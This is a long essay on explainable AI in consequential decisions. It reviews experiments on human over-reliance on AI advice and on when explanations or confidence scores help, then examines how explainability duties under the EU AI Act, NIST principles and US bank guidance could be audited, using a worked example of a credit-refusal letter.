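*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' $g$, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Comparison | Effect ($g$) |
| --- | --- |
| Human with AI, against human alone | +0.64 |
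| Human with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the human alone was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better than the human | −0.54 |

People generally did better with AI advice than without it, but when they were worse than the AI at a task, the two together tended to do worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. They illustrate this with an AI that was 73% accurate at two tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. At identifying birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI.

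Neither explanations nor displays of the system's confidence made a significant difference to these effects. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers should pay less attention to both, which seems too strong. The comparison is mostly between different experiments, which varied greatly, and it concerns overall performance. If explanations made people reject fewer right answers but accept more wrong ones, as in Bansal and colleagues' study, average performance could stay the same while the mistakes harmed different people.

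### Making people think first

People may also ignore an explanation because they have already accepted the answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested ways to prevent this. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions that were right 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to click, wait 30 seconds or give their own answer.

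The researchers analysed results from 199 people. When the AI named the wrong ingredient, people who were shown its explanation right away followed its advice 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. In the slower versions, the figures were 48% and 27%. Slowing people down helped, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI, who found the right ingredient in 49% of the same cases.

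Across all the meals, the slower versions were about as accurate as the others (57% against 56%). People using them apparently also rejected more of the AI's good suggestions. Those who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a lender that chooses the version its staff trust most might well choose a worse one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found something similar in their third experiment, where participants estimated every price before they knew a model would help them. Those with a readable model then corrected its large mistakes better than people had in the first two experiments. It might therefore be worth asking a loan officer for a provisional decision before showing the score, though this would take time and could also lead the officer to overrule more good decisions.

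### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people often over-rely on a system to save effort. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task alone, many people will accept the system's answer without doing either. In several earlier experiments, the explanations saved people little work. One experiment asked people to estimate the calories in a meal, and the explanation listed the calories in each ingredient, which were about as hard to judge as the meal itself.

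Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For half the participants, the screen highlighted the route to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so a person could find the mistake by following it.

In the first study, which had 340 participants, the highlighted route reduced over-reliance on mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but not on those of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. The researchers had expected an effect on the 25 by 25 mazes too, so the saving in effort apparently has to be quite large. In later studies, over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to check, and also when people earned more for a correct answer.

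One can put the idea roughly as follows. Let $q$ be the chance that the answer is wrong, $d$ the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, $V$ the value to the person of correcting it and $c$ the effort of checking. Then checking is worthwhile if

$$q\,d\,V>c.$$

Suppose a system is wrong in 20% of cases and a check reveals half of its mistakes. Each check then has a $0.2\times0.5=0.1$ chance of finding a mistake, so checking is worthwhile only if correcting a mistake is worth more than ten times the effort of a check. If the system is wrong in only 1% of cases, correcting a mistake must be worth more than 200 times that effort. People may therefore check a very accurate system less and miss a larger share of its mistakes.

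A correction may also be worth much less to the officer than to Ana. It could get her a loan, but it might only add to the officer's queue. If supervisors discourage staff from disagreeing with a score, as the Houston teachers alleged, $V$ could even be negative. A better explanation can lower $c$ or raise $d$, but it can't do much to stop an employer from punishing people who find mistakes.

### Evidence beside the answer

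Language models can write explanations in ordinary sentences, but these aren't necessarily easier to check. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online participants assessed a language model's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of them wrong. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the model's certainty as a percentage. All participants could open two documents the model had used before choosing whether to use its verdict or do more research.

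People used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference to either figure. They said they had relied on the documents more often than on anything else. People without a written explanation opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Some people seem to have read the explanation in place of some of the documents.

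The study didn't include a group without documents, so it can't show how much the documents reduced over-reliance. Participants could also reject a verdict without giving their own answer, which is easier than what most jobs require. In a small earlier trial, the researchers had asked people whether each claim was true. Participants often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute time limit. The change was reasonable for an experiment about AI advice, but the trial suggests that people with good evidence and enough time may not need the advice.

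People check evidence more often when it is easy to reach. Warren and colleagues report that people in earlier studies followed links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. In their own study, where the documents opened on the same screen, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim.

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players working in teams. The players gave their own answer, saw answers and explanations from two AI systems, and then decided on a final answer together. Their initial answers were right 43% of the time, and their final answers 82%. Picking one of the two AI answers at random would have been right 59% of the time, and always picking the better one with hindsight would have been right 78%.

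This differs from the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found, because the players were worse than the AI but still improved on its results. The setting was unusually favourable, as the question writers had chosen questions on which people and AI had different weaknesses. The players also knew the subject, could discuss it, and had several rounds to learn how their AI teammates performed. When the two AI systems disagreed, teams gradually became much better at picking the right one.

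The players gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer in only 1.7% of the cases where they had been right. They more often failed to adopt a correct AI answer, in 3.9% of cases. The 1.7% should not be compared with the 64% from the meal experiment, because the players already had their own answer, while many people in the meal experiment saw the suggestion before they had one. The players did much worse when one AI system agreed with their wrong answer and the other gave the right one, failing to switch 64.5% of the time.

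Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited particular clues in the question. However, players generally weren't very good at judging explanations. Signs of coherent reasoning and an understanding of the question were among the best predictors of a correct answer, but players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or repeated the question's wording. The researchers didn't assign explanations at random, so clearer explanations may have come with easier questions.

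### When a confidence score helps

A confidence score is much quicker to read than an explanation, but it helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Bansal and colleagues adjusted RoBERTa's scores on the reviews to make them more accurate, and people did well with them. Chen and colleagues also report that confidence scores improved decisions about meals. (Their study had only 18 people in each group, and its abstract and results disagree about whether written explanations helped.)

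In Warren and colleagues' study, people used 63% of the verdicts that came with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. The researchers had chosen the claims so that the model was right equally often at both levels, so the certainty number people were responding to was no help in judging whether a verdict was right.

The trivia players had a different problem. Their two AI systems came from different builders, so 90% confidence from one might not mean the same as 90% from the other. In one question, they had to name the element halfway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One system answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen with 87%. Boron has atomic number 5 and fluorine has 9, so the answer is nitrogen, which has 7. The players got this right, but in general, when the systems disagreed, choosing the more confident one was hardly better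 than guessing.

### Professionals and online workers

Most of this evidence comes from people with little at stake. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople, mostly online workers, and 7 used a simulated AI. Some online workers make little effort. The meal experiment excluded 49 of its 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. Experiments also tend to include many wrong AI answers so that researchers can measure over-reliance, while a loan officer might see a long run of correct decisions before a bad one.

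The studies of professionals don't show that expertise solves the problem. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced that prediction. The last increase wasn't statistically significant. A surgeon can see that the highlighted region contains a tumour and still not know whether the AI has classified it correctly.

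Experts may also like an explanation that doesn't help them. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, asked 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 laypeople to use a system that predicted where crime would occur. Explanations that combined text and pictures raised the officers' trust without improving their decisions, and no form of explanation produced appropriate trust in either group. The result for experts is weak evidence by itself, because only 12 officers were divided among four versions, but it agrees with the neurosurgeons' results.

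In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed a series of invented patients and said after each one how much they trusted the AI. When the AI was wrong and a doctor had first reached a different diagnosis, the doctor accepted the AI's diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When their trust was low, doctors rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Their trust depended partly on how recent cases had gone, which isn't a good guide to the next patient.

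The researchers then had the AI give reasons for its diagnosis when trust was low, and reasons why the diagnosis might be wrong when trust was high. Each change reduced the mistake it targeted, both for doctors and for laypeople answering science questions. Giving supporting reasons every time made the doctors' decisions less accurate overall. The same kind of explanation can therefore help or harm, depending on how much the reader already trusts the AI.

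This would be hard to do in a bank. The doctors learned the correct diagnosis after every case, but a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so its staff can't adjust their trust in the same way. Srinivasan and Thomason also couldn't reliably work out people's trust from their behaviour, so a system would have to keep asking them how much they trust it. The study was small, with only 20 doctors in each group.

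Some studies leave out cases where the system is wrong, which matter most for testing whether explanations help people judge when to trust it. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes an experiment in which all the AI's advice was correct. Anyone who followed the advice more often would have done better, so the improvement in accuracy can't show whether explanations would help clinicians notice a mistake.

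### Whether explanations must let people check the answer

These results suggest that explanations improve decisions only when they let people verify the answer. The mazes are the best evidence for this, because anyone can check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, and such a route proves that the exit is right. The highlighted words in a beer review don't prove that the answer is right. Nor does the price a model gives a bathroom show that a flat is worth the total, or a bright area on a brain scan show that the diagnosis is right.

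The researchers had written a program to draw the route, and no AI had used it to find the exit. The route worked without being faithful to the AI because it gave people a reason to accept the answer, whatever had produced that answer. A perfectly faithful attribution can fail to give them such a reason. From −5, −10, −20 and +13, Ana's officer can tell how the scorecard compared her with people who just passed, but not whether the lender should trust the result.

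The mazes also show that an explanation doesn't always help, even when people can use it to check the answer. People could check the highlighted route on the smaller mazes too, but the highlighting made no difference, presumably because they could easily solve those mazes themselves.

The claim itself also has counterexamples. The note about a flat's odd layout didn't let anyone verify its price, but it helped people notice that the model might be wrong. The reasons for and against a diagnosis didn't prove anything either, and the language model wrote reasons against right and wrong diagnoses alike. These reasons seem to have worked largely by making people reconsider when they were too trusting or too suspicious. A compulsory ten-second pause, which gave people no information, also reduced over-reliance among those with high trust.

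If a system is much more accurate than its users, explanations can also raise users' accuracy by making them follow the system more often without checking its answers. This hardly counts as helping them judge when to trust it, since they would be even more accurate if they always followed it.

The claim is therefore too strong, although verification is the best-supported way to catch a particular mistake. Warnings about unusual cases and well-calibrated confidence scores can show people where to look, but people then need something to check. Ana's officer could compare "car loan, 4,000 outstanding" with her proof of repayment in a minute, and would be more likely to do so if a display put the two side by side. The officer can't check in the same way whether Ana will repay a new loan, and has to rely on how well the scorecard has predicted repayment by similar borrowers.

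## How explainability requirements are checked

An auditor has to check whether thousands of letters like Ana's are true and usable, but most of the legal duties are too vague to test as written. Article 86 of the AI Act, for example, requires "clear and meaningful" explanations. Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enlightenment 4.0*, a study for Austria's consumer protection ministry, that the article doesn't specify in detail how companies should comply or what they must tell people.

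### Turning a vague duty into a test

Official bodies also differ on whose understanding counts. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) note that American regulators define explainability as how a system uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD defines it by whether the people affected can understand how the system reached its result. A lender could satisfy the American definition with a document that only its engineers can understand.

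To test a letter, someone has to settle what the law leaves open. Suppose Ana's lender and its auditor agree on these terms:

- The reader is a refused applicant with no training in statistics, who wants to find mistakes in the file and decide whether to contest the refusal.
- The letter must give two principal reasons, the recorded data and points behind each, the total, the cut-off, and a way to ask for a review.
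- The reasons must match the ones the auditor recalculates in at least 99% of cases.
- At least 80 of 100 test readers must be able to tell which records to check, and whether a given correction would have changed the result.
- The lender must keep the data, model version and settings behind every letter, so that an outsider can repeat the calculation.

No law sets these numbers, and another auditor might reasonably choose different ones. But once they are in writing, everyone can tell whether the lender has met them.

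The terms involve three separate checks.

| Check | What the auditor needs | A letter that passes could still |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does an explanation exist? | The letter and its date | give a false reason |
| Is it true? | The logged data, the model and its settings | be too hard for Ana to follow |
| Can people use it? | Answers from test readers | be clear, convincing and wrong |

The first check is by far the cheapest, since a clerk can do it with a checklist.

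*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws similar distinctions. The first principle is that a system gives some evidence or reasons, whether or not these are correct or intelligible. The second is that the intended readers understand the explanation, and the third is that it correctly reflects how the system produced its output. The third principle is separate from the accuracy of the decision, since a lender can be right to refuse someone a loan but give an incorrect explanation of why it did. The fourth principle is that a system operates only in the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output.

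Phillips and colleagues also collect ways to measure whether people understand an explanation. One is to show people a case and its result, then ask them to predict what the system would do if the case were slightly different. An auditor could show people Ana's letter and ask whether she would have passed with 65 points for debt instead of 45. The correct answer, found by running the scorecard, is yes. If people who read the letter do no better than people who didn't, the letter has failed, even if they liked it. Phillips and colleagues found little work on measurement for the fourth principle and didn't discuss how to evaluate it.

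The NIST principles are voluntary and have no pass marks. Nobody has to show NIST any evidence, and outsiders see the model only if its owner lets them.

The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) have since published a longer guide, the technical specification TS 6254. It defines explainability as a property that lets "a given human audience" understand the reasons for a system's behaviour, so anyone who uses the definition has to name the audience. It covers the aims of different groups, including auditors, regulators and the people a system affects, and the evaluation of the component that produces explanations. An annex in a March 2025 draft lists ways explanations can go wrong, such as readers seeing what they already believe or an explanation being too persuasive.

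However, the specification's stated scope is to describe methods and give guidance on which suit which aims. If a lender tells an auditor that it followed TS 6254, the auditor learns something about how the lender chose its method, but not how many of the lender's letters are false. Ana would also have to pay 204 Swiss francs to read the document.

### What providers must show under the AI Act

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act apply to companies that supply high-risk systems, which the Act calls providers. Under Article 13, a system must be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its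 limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and override it.

Neither article sets a minimum accuracy for explanations. Both concern what the lender and its staff can understand, so a provider could comply fully without Ana learning anything.

Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to establish that the system meets the Act's requirements. For credit scoring, hiring and public benefits, the provider does this itself by checking its own quality management and technical documentation, and then signs a declaration. The Act provides for an outside assessor only for some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. A lender that builds its own credit model is both its provider and its user, so the same company supplies the required information, receives it and certifies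 that it is sufficient.

National authorities can demand the documentation later, but they can see the source code only if they need it and other checks have proved insufficient. A lender can therefore start using a credit model to refuse applicants before anyone outside the company has examined it.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail missing from the articles. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers, which is called a "presumption of conformity". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard gives this presumption only after the Commission has reviewed it and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

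Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing these standards. On 12 July 2026 they adopted one on quality management, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). It covers how a provider organises its work, which is only distantly related to testing whether a letter is true. CEN's catalogue entry for the standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), listed it as "Not Harmonized" that summer.

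The standards that matter more for explanations were further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* includes drafts on transparency and human oversight. The human oversight draft was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that neither of the two logging standards was final.

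To save time, the standards bodies may skip the final vote on a draft that did well in the consultation. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the bodies will then deal with the comments in the next version. If a consumer group objects to a weak test for explanations, providers could therefore still rely on that test for years before anyone revises it.

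These duties were postponed to December 2027 partly so that companies would have the standards first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, notes that Annex III covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness but excludes those that detect financial fraud. If a fraud filter had stopped Ana's application before it reached the scorecard, the lender might not have had to meet Articles 13 and 14 for the program that refused her.

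### Bank supervisors and model risk

Banking supervisors have more experience checking models than most regulators. American banks long followed 2011 guidance on "model risk", the risk that a wrong or misused model harms the bank. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

The new guidance describes a fairly demanding review. Validators examine a model's design, data and assumptions, and may use measures of interpretability to do so. They compare its predictions with actual outcomes and keep monitoring it once it is in use. The review also includes "effective challenge" from experts with enough knowledge, independence and standing in the bank to get a model changed. If a bank does all this, people other than the developers will have examined the model closely.

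But the guidance isn't enforceable. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and leaves out generative AI and AI agents, so it doesn't cover a language model that decides on loans or writes the reasons for refusing them. It also leaves out fixed rules with no statistical basis. Ana's scorecard would probably count as a model if the lender had fitted its points to repayment data, but a rule that automatically rejects anyone with a recent bankruptcy would not, even though it can decide a case by itself.

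Another problem is that the guidance defines model risk by its financial consequences, and its examples are mostly about harm to the bank. The bank may lose nothing if it gives Ana a false reason and she believes it. A validator could thoroughly test whether the scorecard predicts repayment without reading any refusal letters.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced the same guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026). It also withdrew its 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models, which had an appendix on compliance with the law. The agencies said they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including the kinds of AI that the guidance leaves out.

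Supervisors elsewhere have left similar gaps. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States (the American ones have since been replaced). Only a couple of the guidelines mentioned explainability explicitly, although many of their other requirements depended on it. None explicitly covered a bank's obligations to the customers affected by its models.

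The guidelines differ most on models that banks buy from other companies. In the Emirates, a bank must treat such a model as unfit for use if the bank doesn't fully understand it. Japan's regulator accepts that a bank may have to validate such a model with the best information it can get. The stricter rule would affect many banks, since half of the British firms in the 2024 survey said they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from someone else.

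Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think supervisors may have to accept complex models that are hard to explain if they perform better and the bank adds safeguards. This is reasonable for managing a bank's own risks, but less convincing when the bank refuses an application, because the bank gets much of the benefit of better predictions while the applicant gets a worse explanation.

### An audit of 300 refusal letters

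Refusal letters in the United States are easier to test, because Regulation B sets out what they must contain. An examiner can quickly see whether a lender wrote within 30 days and named specific reasons. The lender must keep the information it used and a copy of the letter for 25 months, so the examiner can compare the two. If a model made the decision, an auditor can also recalculate the reasons.

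Suppose an auditor does this for Ana's lender:

1. The auditor takes the full list of last year's refusals and picks 300 at random.
2. For each one, the lender hands over the data it logged at the time, the version of the scorecard then in use, the cut-off, and the settings of its method for choosing reasons.
3. The auditor reruns the scorecard and confirms that it gives the logged score and a refusal.
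4. The auditor recalculates the two principal reasons and compares them with the letter.
5. The auditor counts the mismatches, using a definition of "mismatch" that both sides agreed on beforehand.

For the last step, if the lender uses a method that relies on random samples, such as SHAP, the auditor should first run it several times on the same files to see how often its results differ. The auditor also has to decide whether two names for nearly the same thing, such as 30-day and 60-day arrears, count as a match.

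Finding no mismatches doesn't prove that there are none among the other letters. If the true share of mismatches is $p$, the chance that 300 random letters contain none is $(1-p)^{300}$. This chance is 5% when

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx 0.01.$$

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, which just meets the agreed threshold. If the lender refuses 50,000 people a year, almost 500 of them could still get letters with the wrong reasons. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 letters with no mismatches.

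If the auditor finds six mismatches, the best estimate of the lender's mismatch rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%. The true rate could still be under 1%, since a lender at exactly 1% would produce six or more mismatches about 8% of the time. Whether the lender fails therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. It clearly fails if it must show that it meets the threshold, but if the auditor must show that it doesn't, the result is inconclusive and the auditor needs a bigger sample.

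A good overall result can also hide a bad one for a particular group. Suppose 30 of the 300 letters went to people with very short credit histories. Even if all 30 were correct, up to about 9.5% of all letters to this group could be wrong. An auditor who suspects that the lender's method works badly for this group should draw a separate, larger sample of their letters.

### What a perfect score would leave untested

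This audit tests whether the lender followed its own method, not whether the method was good. Ana's two principal reasons change with the reference group, but the auditor would use whichever group the lender chose, get the same two reasons the lender gave, and record a match.

The audit would also miss the mistake that mattered most to her, which was that the scorecard counted a car loan she had already repaid. The log contains the same wrong data, so the auditor would recalculate 45 points for debt, confirm that debt was a principal reason, and count the letter as correct even though the refusal was a mistake. To catch this, someone has to compare a sample of the logged data with outside evidence, such as statements from the companies that made the loans.

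An auditor can at least find out how much the choice of reference group matters by recalculating all 300 sets of reasons with the other permitted group. If most of the letters change, the lender should have to explain why it prefers one group, ideally with a justification written before it saw which letters each group would produce. The auditor could also test the explanation method, for example by planting a known rule in a copy of the model and checking whether the method finds it.

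### Checking benefit explanations against the rules

An explanation of a benefit decision has to agree with the law as well as with the computer system. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) describes a program that automatically tests for this agreement and applies it to CalFresh, California's version of the federal food assistance scheme.

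The program uses a language model, OpenAI's o1, to translate each CalFresh rule into a logical formula with a reference to its source. It then translates the agency's explanation in the same way and adds the facts of the case. A solver, a program that looks for contradictions, checks whether the rules, facts, explanation and decision are all consistent with one another. If they aren't, it returns a small set of rules that conflict with the explanation.

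In one case, the county ended a single San Diego man's food assistance because his gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one. He earned \$728.11 a month and received another \$1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, for a total of \$2,678.41. The researchers used a limit of \$2,082. The solver found no contradiction. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" but kept the explanation, the solver found a contradiction and identified the right rule.

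They repeated this for 50 cases from public records of appeal hearings, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. Each case appeared once with its real outcome and once with the outcome reversed. The program told the two apart every time in four of the areas and 90% of the time for student status. It was worse at identifying which rule had been broken. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.83 for citizenship and 0.51 for income.

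The faulty explanations were very easy to detect, so the accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. A letter that grants someone benefits because their income is too high is absurd, and few agencies would send it. Real explanations tend to fail in subtler ways, by relying on a wrong fact, leaving out a second reason or being too vague to answer. The letter to the family that Arunkumar described correctly stated that the family's assets were over the limit, but didn't mention the home that also disqualified them. A checker of this kind would presumably pass that letter, because excess assets do justify a refusal.

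The San Diego case has a similar problem. At his hearing, the man didn't dispute the amounts. He said someone had told him that unemployment benefits wouldn't count as income. The county's notice was consistent with the law, but as quoted it didn't address that misunderstanding.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge several of these limits. They chose cases that depended on a single rule, and they reconstructed the explanations from hearing decisions because the original files weren't available. They also note that formal rules can't fully capture provisions that call for judgement, and that translation mistakes can affect the result. A newer language model might translate better, but it wouldn't make the test cases more realistic.

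The program needs no access to the agency's own system, so a claimant's lawyer could run it on a letter without anyone's permission. But without that access, the program can only test whether the stated reason would justify the decision. An agency that rejected someone for an unlawful reason and then cited a lawful one would pass. The researchers have published their code and data so that others can repeat the work.

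### Few penalties for bad explanations

Public enforcement actions over bad explanations are rare. In 2023, Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after it automatically refused a man a credit card and gave him only general information about its scoring when he asked why. He had a high regular income and a good credit score. In 2025, Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 because it hadn't properly answered customers with good credit who asked why it had automatically refused them cards. Courts have also acted on poor explanations, in the cases of CK in Austria, the Uber drivers in the Netherlands and the people who lost home care in Idaho.

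In most of these cases, the organisation had explained too little, which an official can usually tell by reading the letter. A false explanation is much harder to spot. The court in CK's case suspected one only because the agency had given her a favourable score that was inconsistent with the refusal. None of these cases seems to have begun with an authority sampling letters and recalculating the reasons. The lack of fines for false reasons is therefore weak evidence that lenders' reasons are true.

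### Secrets, missing logs and paid auditors

An auditor can examine a lender's model in confidence and publish only the sample size, the definition of a mismatch and the number of mismatches. This addresses lenders' frequent objection that they can't let outsiders check a model because it is a trade secret. In CK's case, the Court of Justice similarly required secret material to go to an authority or court first.

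Checking an explanation is harder when even the lender doesn't have the model. The Federal Reserve recognizes in its guidance that a bank might not receive the code, data or method behind a product it buys. The bank still has to give accurate reasons for a refusal, but it may have to take the seller's word for them. It could insist that the contract include a right to audit, or have the seller run test cases chosen by the auditor.

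The auditor also needs to know that the model it examines is the one that refused Ana. Whenever a lender introduces a new version, it could compute a fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and deposit it with a third party. The auditor could then compare that fingerprint with the one for the model it was given, and the lender would not have to publish the model.

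These checks depend on records of the decision. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and companies to keep the logs for at least six months, but it lists what each entry must contain only for certain biometric systems. A log might show that the system gave Ana 180 points on a certain date without showing that she lost the 20 points she needed because of a car loan. Regulation B is better here because it requires lenders to keep the information they used, but its list of records doesn't mention the model version.

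Auditors shouldn't drop the cases they can't reproduce. If 30 of the 300 files are incomplete and the other 270 match, the share of mismatches in the sample could be anywhere from zero to 10%. A lender that reported "no errors found" would be hiding its worst problem, the incomplete files, and allowing this would give it a reason to keep poor records.

Finally, auditors may be reluctant to find fault with whoever pays them. A bank's own validators know its models best, but they work for the bank, and an outside firm may hope for another contract next year. It would help if the supervisor chose the auditor and the lender only paid the bill, and if the people who selected the explanation method had no part in grading it. In any case, the auditor should draw the sample from the full list of refusals, because finding no mismatches means very little if the lender picked the 300 letters itself.
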